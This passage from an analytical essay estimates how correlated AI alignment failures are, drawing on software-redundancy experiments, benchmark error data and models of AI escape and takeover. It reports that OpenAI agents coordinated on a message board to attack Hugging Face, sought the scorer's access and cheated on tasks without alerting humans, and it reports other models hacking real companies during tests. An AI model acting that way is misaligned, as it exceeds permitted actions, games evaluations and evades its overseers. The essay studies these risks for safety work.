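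Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In another of their examples, about 99% of inputs give no programmer any trouble, and even the hardest inputs defeat only one programmer in ten. A typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs nevertheless fail together nearly 150 times as often as independence implies. If failures were independent, five programs taking a majority vote would have a failure rate below one in a billion. With this spread of difficulty it takes 17. (Eckhardt and Lee made up the spread, because nobody had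 measured one.)

The same formula applies to AI systems if $x$ stands for the circumstances all the systems share, such as the training method or the state of alignment research, and $\theta$ for the failure rate of systems trained in those circumstances. The beta-factor model is a special case with only two possible circumstances, a rare one in which $\theta$ is 100% and the usual one in which it is 0.9%. The chance that two particular systems both fail is then about 1 in 925, compared with 1 in 10,000 if failures were independent.

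The result assumes that all the programs come from one population of programmers. If two teams worked in very different ways, inputs that were hard for one might be easy for the other, and joint failures could even be rarer than if the programs failed independently.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by email so that nobody would accidentally pass on a hint.

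Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a shared set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

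The programs were individually very reliable: six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

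Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those and about 600 others. If the programs had failed independently, the two would probably have had no failures in common.

About half of the faults the researchers found turned up in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. But programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

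Programs also failed on the same inputs because of quite different mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say they were puzzled by joint failures whose causes looked unrelated and sometimes lay in entirely different parts of the programs. Eckhardt and Lee's model would roughly predict this, since in that model the chance of failure depends only on the difficulty of the input.

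Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, because the people who write the tests can have the same blind spots as the people who write the programs. If so, thorough testing lowers $p$ but raises $\beta$, because a larger fraction of the remaining risk is shared. The same could easily be true of AI systems that developers test and correct before release.

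Advocates of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, fiercely criticized the experiment. They called it a casual classroom exercise with inadequate testing, on a problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own flight-control project, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count and that the UCLA project had not tested for independence. Their own programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the longer UCLA specification had dictated the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to UCLA's and had one of the critics on its team, also rejected independence.

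Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. The complaint about scale is more convincing, because a single small problem can't show how strongly failures are correlated elsewhere. They said this themselves in the original paper. They also didn't claim that redundancy was useless. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. If failures had been independent, it would have fallen to about 1 in a million.

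In later experiments, programs also failed together more often than independence would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 programs from the same specification, and found 429 joint failures where 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have allowed. These failures are bugs in ordinary programs, so they give no direct estimate of $\beta$ for AI systems with dangerous dispositions, but they make independence a poor default assumption. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming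 independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### Uncertainty about whether the method works

Even if systems trained with a given method fail independently of one another, their failures are correlated for anyone who doesn't know how good the method is.

For example, assessors might think there is a 90% chance that a method works every time, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw and fails on one system in ten. The per-system failure rate is then $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1\%$. If the method fails on the first system, the assessors learn that the flaw is real, and the chance that it also fails on the second rises from 1% to 10%.

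With 100 systems, the chance of at least one failure is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{100})$, or about 10%. If the flaw exists, there is a 55% chance of ten or more failures, so the overall chance of ten or more is about 5.5%. That is about 700,000 times the chance if each system had a known and independent 1% chance of failing.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula works here too, with the quality of the method as the shared circumstance. The variance of the failure rate is $0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.09^2 = 0.0009$. Adding $p^2 = 0.0001$ gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that two particular systems both fail. This is almost the same as in the beta-factor example, but the two cases have little else in common:

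| All with a 1% failure rate | Two particular systems both fail | At least one of 100 fails | Ten or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 8 in 100 million | practically zero |
| Shared cause, $\beta$ = 10% | 1 in 925 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Uncertain method | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5.5% | practically zero |

Measuring how often pairs of systems fail together is therefore not enough. If a catastrophe requires ten failures, the uncertain method is about 55 times as dangerous as the shared cause, but if it requires 100, only the shared cause is dangerous. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how software programs fail together.

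Nuclear risk analysts call this effect *state-of-knowledge correlation*. If they estimate the failure rates of two identical valves from the same records, an estimate that is too low for one valve is too low for both. Squaring the average failure rate then understates the chance that both valves fail. Deng (2018) relates this to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. Guidance from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, covers how to allow for it.

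This correlation comes from the assessors' uncertainty about whether the method has the flaw, not from one system's failure causing another's. It still matters because developers have to decide whether to train the systems before they know whether the flaw exists, and the total risk limit applies to the probability as they can judge it at that point.

The objection does point to a practical difference, because developers can reduce this kind of correlation by learning more about the method before they use it widely. In the example, a test that reliably revealed the flaw would let them drop the method if it was flawed and use it safely if it wasn't. The chance of at least one failure from this method would fall from 10% to zero, even though the method had not improved.

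## Judging how strongly AI systems fail together

The shared fraction of 10% used so far is only an illustration. Without failure records, an estimate for AI systems has to start from how failures could become shared, and most of the evidence is indirect.

AI systems may fail together for five main reasons. Instances of one system have the same weights. Separately trained systems may start from the same base model (a general model that developers then train further), learn from similar data by similar methods, or train on one another's outputs. Finally, instances that can communicate may lead each other to do things that few of them would have done alone.

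### The argument that all systems will be alike

Some alignment researchers expect $\beta$ to be close to 100%. They think, mostly for economic reasons, that the advanced systems in use at any one time will be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. Training a frontier system costs far more than running it, so most organizations will use an existing one, perhaps slightly adapted. A company or government that insists on its own system will copy a recipe that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to help build later ones, which will tend to inherit their alignment or lack of it.

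If this is right, no aligned systems would be available to help contain the misaligned ones. There might also be no isolated early failure to serve as a warning, and much would depend on the first advanced system.

Reusing existing systems mainly affects the number of systems, $N$, because copies of one system are only instances of it. The point about reuse has also held up less well than the rest, since several companies have trained their own frontier models instead of licensing one. The points about copied recipes and inherited alignment are stronger.

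Critics reply that systems can share an algorithm but differ in their fine-tuning, which may be what determines alignment. Defenders of the argument answer that fine-tuning a general enough model only points it to a task, and doesn't change whether it is trying to do what its developers want. The midtraining experiments described earlier count against that answer, because they dealt with misbehavior that a model learns on one narrow task and then shows in other situations.

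Critics also expect developers to correct their methods when something visibly goes wrong, which would make later systems differ from earlier ones. And even if all systems were misaligned, it isn't obvious why they would all have the same goals. (This affects whether failed systems would help each other, more than how many there would be.)

Both sides have used historical analogies. By the Second World War the major powers all flew metal monoplanes of broadly similar design, which suggests that competitors converge. But the Manhattan Project developed two different bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work. AI developers could likewise pay for diversity as insurance, though competition gives them little reason to.

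A later attempt to find technical support for the argument drew on statistics. The expected squared error of a model's predictions has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

The variance of separately trained models measures how widely their predictions scatter around their average. As neural networks grow, variance rises to a peak and then falls, so very large models trained for the same task may make nearly the same predictions. Neural networks also seem to favor simple functions even before training, which could lead different training setups to similar solutions.

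This is weak evidence about alignment, because variance is an average over ordinary inputs and a dangerous disposition may appear only in rare situations. Two engineering assistants that behaved identically on all but one request in a billion would show almost no variance, even if one of them was a failure.

### How similar the mistakes of different models are

Researchers can compare the ordinary mistakes of many systems, though they can't yet compare the systems for catastrophic dispositions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. This happened 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared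 with 13% for random choices among the wrong answers, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

Models that share a base model can give the same wrong answer almost every time they both fail. Two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If there is an undisclosed link, it would be a mistake to count them as two independent systems.

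Across all pairs, though, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Accuracy mattered much more on the second leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed roughly 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group from other developers. Their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. That agreement can be large, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

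Even after this correction, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so the trend probably doesn't arise just because strong models have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. This pattern was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions, which is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes systems more diverse. The trend also means that progress could lower the failure rate $p$ while raising $\beta$, as Knight and Leveson suspected software testing does.

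Other kinds of tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 among 15 small models on estimation questions. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest.

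*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different companies is weak evidence that AI systems fail independently, because developers train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models and test against common benchmarks. These results don't justify giving AI systems from different companies the tenfold discount that nuclear analysts apply between reactor units.

Some pairs of models are still more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models generate text by testing how well their outputs compress together. Pairs that differed more failed together less often, even after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. A regulator could perhaps use a measure like this to check whether supposedly diverse systems really are.

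### How often every model fails at once

Under the beta-factor model, the correlation between two systems' failures is almost equal to $\beta$ when failures are rare. For example, with a failure rate of 1% and a $\beta$ of 10%, the correlation is 0.099. Correlations between pairs of models may therefore seem to give an estimate of $\beta$.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. The earlier comparison of a shared cause with an uncertain method illustrated this.

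Chen therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. Dividing that rate by the best model's error rate gives the share of its errors that all the others make too, which is the nearest equivalent to $\beta$ in these data:

| Test | Models | Average correlation between pairs | Best model wrong | All models wrong | Share of best model's errors made by all |
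|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 15 | 0.46 | 7.7% | 3.3% | 43% |
| Harder multiple-choice questions | 15 | 0.38 | 15.0% | 3.0% | 20% |
| Competition math | 67 | 0.53 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 32% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Multiple-choice science | 52 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |

Programming and science have nearly the same correlation between pairs of models, but the share of errors common to all models is 45% in programming and zero in science. The science test's multiple-choice format explains much of this difference, since at least one of 52 models will usually guess the right answer from a few options. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the options, all the models failed on 10 of them, which is over half of the best model's errors. Aligning a system is not a multiple-choice task, so the open-ended tests are probably the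 better guide.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a lower figure on a legal benchmark. All 15 models failed the same 1.6% of questions, and the best model failed 9.5%, so about a sixth of the best model's errors were common to all 15. A majority vote of the 15 did worse than the best model alone.

Chen also used a standard statistical model to predict the all-wrong rate in math from the correlations between pairs of AI models. It predicted 2.1%, less than half of the actual 5.2%. The method was accurate for two AI models but did worse as the number grew. Chen's explanation is that some questions make every AI model fail at once, which is the same structure as the beta-factor model. Someone who estimated the risk for 100 systems from pairs could therefore badly underestimate the chance that they all fail.

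These shares are rough. The math figure rests on 17 questions and the programming figure on five, and a wrong answer key would make every model appear to fail. The shares are also for the best model. A typical model makes more errors, so the errors common to all models are a smaller share of its total, about a quarter on the open-ended science questions.

A deeper problem is that developers working on alignment face only one question at a time, whereas a benchmark has hundreds, some easy and some hard, so researchers can see how often every system gets a hard one wrong. The equivalent question for alignment is whether the methods of a given period work at all, and developers may not learn the answer until much later. Getting a math problem wrong also shows a lack of ability, whereas a failure in the sense used here is a disposition, and systems may not share the two to the same degree.

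### Traits passed on through training data

Developers often train models on text from other models, which could spread a flaw from one system to the next. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes a 2025 test of this by Cloud and colleagues. In one example, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats, and the student sometimes picked up the obsession anyway. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in a small Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model.

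If a dangerous disposition could spread in the same way, developers couldn't stop it by removing harmful text from the training data. One failed system could then cause several of its successors to fail. Unlike the shared cause in the beta-factor model, this spread would affect only systems downstream of the failed one.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A fondness for cats is very different from a hidden plan to resist developers. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so other kinds of training might not pass traits on. The effect would also add little to $\beta$ if it worked only between models with the same base, since those already have much in common. It is most likely to occur within one company, where older models often help to train newer ones.

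### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are the best-documented case of many AI agents misbehaving together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of the tens of thousands it launched used a shared message board. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack.

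The agents had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages. About 95% of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many also faced impossible tasks. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually the ones assigned those programs. Many agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 appeared to want access to the scorer or information about it.

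Communication then led agents that had been cheating separately to work together. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Their participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent shared a breakthrough. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

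This is strong evidence that failures among instances of one system are far from independent. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of a few percent, roughly the share of all launched agents that took part, the chance of 90% of the 533 joining would be practically zero. The agents on the board were not a random sample, since many had found it while looking for ways to cheat, but that can't explain such a rapid rise. A developer who tests instances one at a time could therefore see very little misbehavior even if nearly all of them would misbehave once in contact with each other.

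The incident provides much less evidence about separately trained systems, because it involved only two, both from OpenAI. METR's report doesn't give how many agents were launched from each model, so outsiders can't compare how readily the two misbehaved. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined a board dominated by the other model, so they may have gone along with a plan they wouldn't have started. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which is one possible shared cause.

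Even if we set all that aside and treat the incident as two clear failures, one such observation can't settle the value of $\beta$. When $p$ is small, the chance that a second system fails once one has failed is roughly $\beta$, so a second failure is only five times as likely if $\beta$ is 100% as if it is 20%. The evidence is weaker still because the incident became known through the misbehavior of so many agents.

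### Similar incidents at other companies

Models from three other developers also got into real outside systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

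Shared test conditions probably explain much of this. Developers were giving capable models hacking tasks in environments that were less isolated than they thought. For example, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation but had accidentally connected them to the internet. A model trying to follow such instructions could easily attack a real company by mistake.

But the conditions don't explain everything. Anthropic still judged its models' behavior to be misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The OpenAI agents often knew they were exceeding what they were allowed to do. Similar break-ins may therefore have come from different dispositions, which makes them weaker evidence of a common flaw. However, METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies'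 agents, which is harder to attribute to a badly configured test.

Correlated failures can still be harmful when shared conditions cause them. Impossible tasks and weak containment could act like the difficult inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If these conditions make every developer's models more likely to break rules, the models will tend to break them at the same time wherever the conditions arise, including outside tests.

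We can't estimate $\beta$ from these incidents because nobody has published how many models faced similar conditions and behaved well. A controlled comparison would help a lot. Researchers could give each company's models the same impossible task in the same securely isolated environment, with a simulated way out, and record how many instances of each model used it.

### What range of β is reasonable

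None of this evidence measures $\beta$ for catastrophic failures. If systems share dispositions about as much as they share ordinary mistakes, 20% to 50% is a reasonable working range, since most of the shares calculated from Chen's data fall within it. But that assumption is very uncertain. $\beta$ could be close to 100% if the economic argument for similarity is right, or close to zero if companies train for alignment in substantially different ways.

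Fortunately, this uncertainty has little effect on the tolerable failure rate if one failure is enough for catastrophe. With 100 systems and a total limit of 1%, the beta-factor model gives:

| Shared fraction | Tolerable failure rate per system |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 9,950 |
| 20% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 |

Within the working range, correlation between failures loosens the requirement by at most a factor of two. Only near-total correlation would loosen it by a factor of ten, and the evidence for that is far too weak for a developer to rely on. The cautious choice is to assume that failures are independent.

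If a catastrophe requires many systems to fail, the cautious choice is to assume a high $\beta$. For a method that works 99% of the time, a $\beta$ of 20% to 50% gives a 0.2% to 0.5% chance that all 100 systems fail.

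## Deciding how many failed systems the world can withstand

The limit of 1 in 10,000 per system assumes that one failed system is enough for catastrophe. That may be much too pessimistic, because a failed system would have to get past governments, companies and security teams, many of them with capable AI systems of their own.

The *critical number*, $k$, is the smallest number of failed systems that is enough for catastrophe. If systems fail independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of $k$ or more has to stay within the total risk limit:

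$$\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}\le R$$

For 100 systems and a limit of 1%, this gives:

| Critical number | Tolerable failure rate per system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% (1 in 9,950) |
| 2 | 0.15% (1 in 670) |
| 3 | 0.44% (1 in 230) |
| 5 | 1.3% (1 in 77) |
| 10 | 4.2% (1 in 24) |

Raising the critical number from one to two increases the tolerable failure rate by the largest factor, about fifteen, because two independent failures are much rarer than one. At a critical number of ten, the tolerable rate is over 400 times higher than at one. In the opening example, a method that works 99% of the time had a failure rate 63 times the limit. With a critical number of ten, the same failure rate would be far below the limit.

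### Combining the critical number with correlation

A high critical number $k$ makes a catastrophe from coincidental failures less likely, but it doesn't protect against a shared cause that causes every system to fail at once. In the beta-factor model, that shared cause has probability $\beta p$ and results in 100 failures, which is a catastrophe whatever $k$ is. So the tolerable rate cannot exceed $R/\beta$.

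With a critical number of ten, the effect depends heavily on the limit:

| Shared fraction | Tolerable rate, limit of 1% | Tolerable rate, limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.0002% |

At a limit of 1%, a shared fraction of 10% hardly changes the tolerable failure rate. The shared cause uses up less than half of the limit, and the individual causes only have to be slightly rarer to compensate. At a limit of one in a million, the same shared fraction cuts the tolerable rate by a factor of about 1,300. If all failures were independent, ten of them would be so unlikely that each system could have a 1.3% failure rate. But with a shared fraction of 10%, the shared cause alone would then occur 0.13% of the time, which is more than 1,000 times the limit.

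At the stricter limit, the tolerable rate is almost the same for any critical number from 3 to 100. Making the world more robust within this range would therefore help little unless developers also made failures less correlated.

Uncertainty about the method has a similar effect. The method with a possible hidden flaw has an average failure rate of only 1%, but its chance of producing ten or more failures is 5.5%, which is above the 1% limit even when the critical number is ten. The 4.2% in the table applies only to a method whose failure rate is known.

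### Barak's argument from relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Barak's example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With that arsenal it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak thinks a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed, but might fail if it were one of many.

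He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and everyone with neutral, mostly commercial, purposes. The world stays safe as long as defenders are far enough ahead of attackers. He accepts that the ratio needed for safety could change but insists that it is finite. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, he suggested that 5,000 biology experts trying to prevent attacks would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible.

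A ratio like this implies a critical number. Suppose that all systems are equally capable, that the failed ones work together and that all the sound ones defend. If defenders need $d$ times the attackers' capability, then $m$ failed systems win when $N - m < dm$. The critical number is therefore the smallest whole number above $N/(1+d)$. For 100 systems that fail independently and a limit of 1%:

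| Capability defenders need, relative to attackers | Critical number | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51 | 39% |
| 3 times | 26 | 16% |
| 10 times | 10 | 4.2% |
| 30 times | 4 | 0.8% |
| 100 times | 1 | 0.01% |

If defenders needed the 100-to-1 advantage in Barak's example, one failed system among 100 would be too many, because it would face only 99 sound ones. He offered that ratio as a comfortable margin, so the minimum he has in mind is presumably lower. Even the favorable rows overstate how many failures the world can withstand, because most AI systems will do commercial work. If only a tenth of the sound systems help with defense, an equal balance gives a critical number of ten instead of 51. With a shared fraction of 20%, no balance can raise the tolerable rate above 5%.

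The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that a war against a rogue AI might be winnable, but thought Barak's ratios were too optimistic. His main example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Greenblatt guessed that 50 experts with ten years and ample funding could build them, and that keeping deaths below 30% of the population would plausibly take more than 5,000 experts. Defenders could therefore need to outnumber attackers by well over 100 to 1. Antibiotics might keep people alive for a while, but they wouldn't stop most large plants from dying.

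Barak replied that he was not a biology expert and had seen no reason to think the ratio was infinite. He added that governments could confine people to their homes while scientists worked on a solution. Greenblatt thought this would do little against mirror bacteria and might make things worse. Another commenter thought mirror bacteria were too hard to build and could ultimately be countered. All of these numbers are guesses. The critical number depends heavily on whether the true ratio is 10 or 100, and nobody in the exchange had evidence to distinguish between the two.

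Barak and Greenblatt also disagreed about how much harder it gets to kill the last survivors. Barak thought killing 99% of people might be ten times as hard as killing 90%, while Greenblatt thought it might be about twice as hard. Greenblatt added that an AI might not need to go that far. If it started with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of what its adversaries had, it would end up with more than all of them together.

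Another objection in the same discussion is that there may be many dangerous technologies, and defenders have to cope with every one. If they had a 90% chance of stopping each of five, they would stop all five only 59% of the time. This is a good objection to calculating a single ratio for "defense" in general. The critical number is the one for the attack that is hardest to stop.

### A model of AI systems that restrain each other

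The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* turns the idea of safety in numbers into a model. It imagines $n$ AIs whose capabilities are random draws from one distribution. Each has some probability of trying to escape human control, and it succeeds if its capability exceeds the others' combined ability to catch it, $C$. The post works through four versions:

1. The others don't cooperate, so $C$ is the capability of the strongest one. Only the most capable AI can escape, and the chance of catastrophe is the chance that this one tries. Adding more AIs doesn't help. If more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong, it makes things worse, because the strongest of many is usually stronger than the strongest of a few.
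2. The others cooperate perfectly, so $C$ is the sum of their capabilities. An AI can escape only if it outweighs all the rest together, and adding more AIs nearly always helps.
3. Cooperation has a cost. A team of $M$ AIs has its total capability multiplied by $M^{-c}$, where $c$ runs from 0 (perfect cooperation) to 1 (cooperation is useless). The AIs choose the best team they can.
4. Catching and escaping may not be equally hard, so the result is also multiplied by a factor $a$. If $a$ is below 1, escaping is easier.

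The last version contains the others as special cases:

$$C = a \cdot \max_{M}\; M^{-c}\,(X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_M)$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_M$ are the capabilities of the $M$ strongest other AIs. For example, suppose there are 100 equally capable systems, with $c$ at 0.5 and $a$ at about 0.37, the middle of the ranges the post considers. Because cooperation is inefficient, the 99 others are together worth only about 10 systems, and their disadvantage in catching an escaping system reduces that to 3.7. That is enough to stop any single escape. But if $c$ were 0.9, the 99 others would be worth less than one system, and any of the 100 could escape.

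The post then describes a simulation in which each AI has, on average, a 5% chance of trying to escape. It assumes that improvements multiply, so capabilities follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. When the spread in capabilities is modest, the post reports 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is at most 15% with 10 AIs, and uses the
phrase "very confident" for a chance of 1% or less with 200. When the spread is much wider, as it might be after years of compounding improvement, the chance of catastrophe is quite likely to exceed 10% even with 200 AIs.

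These results are less encouraging than they look. The 15% for ten AIs is no better than the risk from one AI, since the post's range for the chance of an escape attempt has almost the same upper bound. The figure for 200 is also hard to reconcile with the model as described. At the middle values and the modest spread, about two of the 200 AIs would be strong enough to escape from all the others, which gives roughly a 9% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 12% for ten AIs. The simulation may have used different settings from those in the text, but with the stated settings, going from 10 to 200 systems helps only a little.

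The post identifies two weak assumptions. The first is that the AIs are independent. Correlated capabilities would help, because they would make a runaway leader less likely, but correlated failures would hurt. If each AI has a 5% failure rate and 20% to 50% of that rate comes from shared causes, there is a 1% to 2.5% chance that every AI fails at once, and adding more AIs does not reduce it.

The second assumption is that every other AI helps to catch the one that escapes, including any that have failed themselves. If failed systems instead cooperate with each other as efficiently as the defenders do, then with 100 equal systems and the middle values, twelve failed systems could escape together, so the critical number is 12. Lowering $a$ from 0.37 to 0.1, which is well within the post's range, reduces the critical number to 1.

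### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom describes a world with a critical number of one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would have been destroyed, because any large population includes a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would use such a weapon even at great cost to themselves.

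Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first acquires much stronger powers to police individuals and to coordinate between countries. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

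Failed AI systems would add to the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković points out that the size of this group can change and that policy should try to shrink it. Lowering the failure rate of AI systems does this. Ćirković also proposes mapping dangerous technologies before anyone invents them, which would help identify where a single attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

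Barak rejects the hypothesis. He expects that if aligned AIs dominate, they will discover any dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare. He adds that Bostrom assumed governments have little capacity for prevention, whereas during COVID-19 they quickly imposed harsh restrictions. One person who replied to Barak drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic, arguing that the restrictions worked only because the virus wasn't deadlier, and that they cost far more than creating such a virus would. The point about cost seems right. If COVID-19 is any guide, defending against a biological attack costs far more than carrying one out, even if defenders can win.

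The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in a post on the *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that people often say technology is letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. This is a reasonable challenge to the general claim, but a weaker one to the specific worry about AI, because past data can't include the effects of tools that didn't exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the spread of AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe.

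### Relying on some AI systems to stop others

In *Godzilla Strategies*, John Wentworth argues against relying on sound AI systems to defeat failed ones. He compares this to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Even if researchers fix every problem they can list, he expects something they didn't think of to happen, leaving one or two monsters loose in the city. He doesn't think solving every known problem makes a plan safe if it has no margin for surprises.

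Many commenters pointed out that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computer memory corrects its own errors, and data centers keep several copies of every file. The reply was that a precise theory explains why error-correcting codes work, and alignment has no such theory. Another commenter made the most important point in the exchange, that these techniques depend on failures being mostly independent. The table illustrates this, with redundancy working very well in the first row for a critical number of ten and much less well in the others.

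Some replies were about incentives. People usually do better when powerful companies or politicians compete for their support than when one has a monopoly. Dividing a fixed amount of AI capability between two rival systems also doesn't add to the total. But competition helps people only while they have something to offer. *Godzilla Strategies* predicts that this will end soon after AI passes human level, and its defenders agree. Wentworth's position is narrower than the analogy suggests. He objects to relying on one AI to protect against another as the *main* safeguard, but grants that this might be a workable addition to a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment.

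Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a more optimistic argument. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, and each could copy whatever strategy the AI used to gain influence. By symmetry, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. The argument relies on the assumption in the title, that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain lasting influence, humans with equal resources can do about as well.

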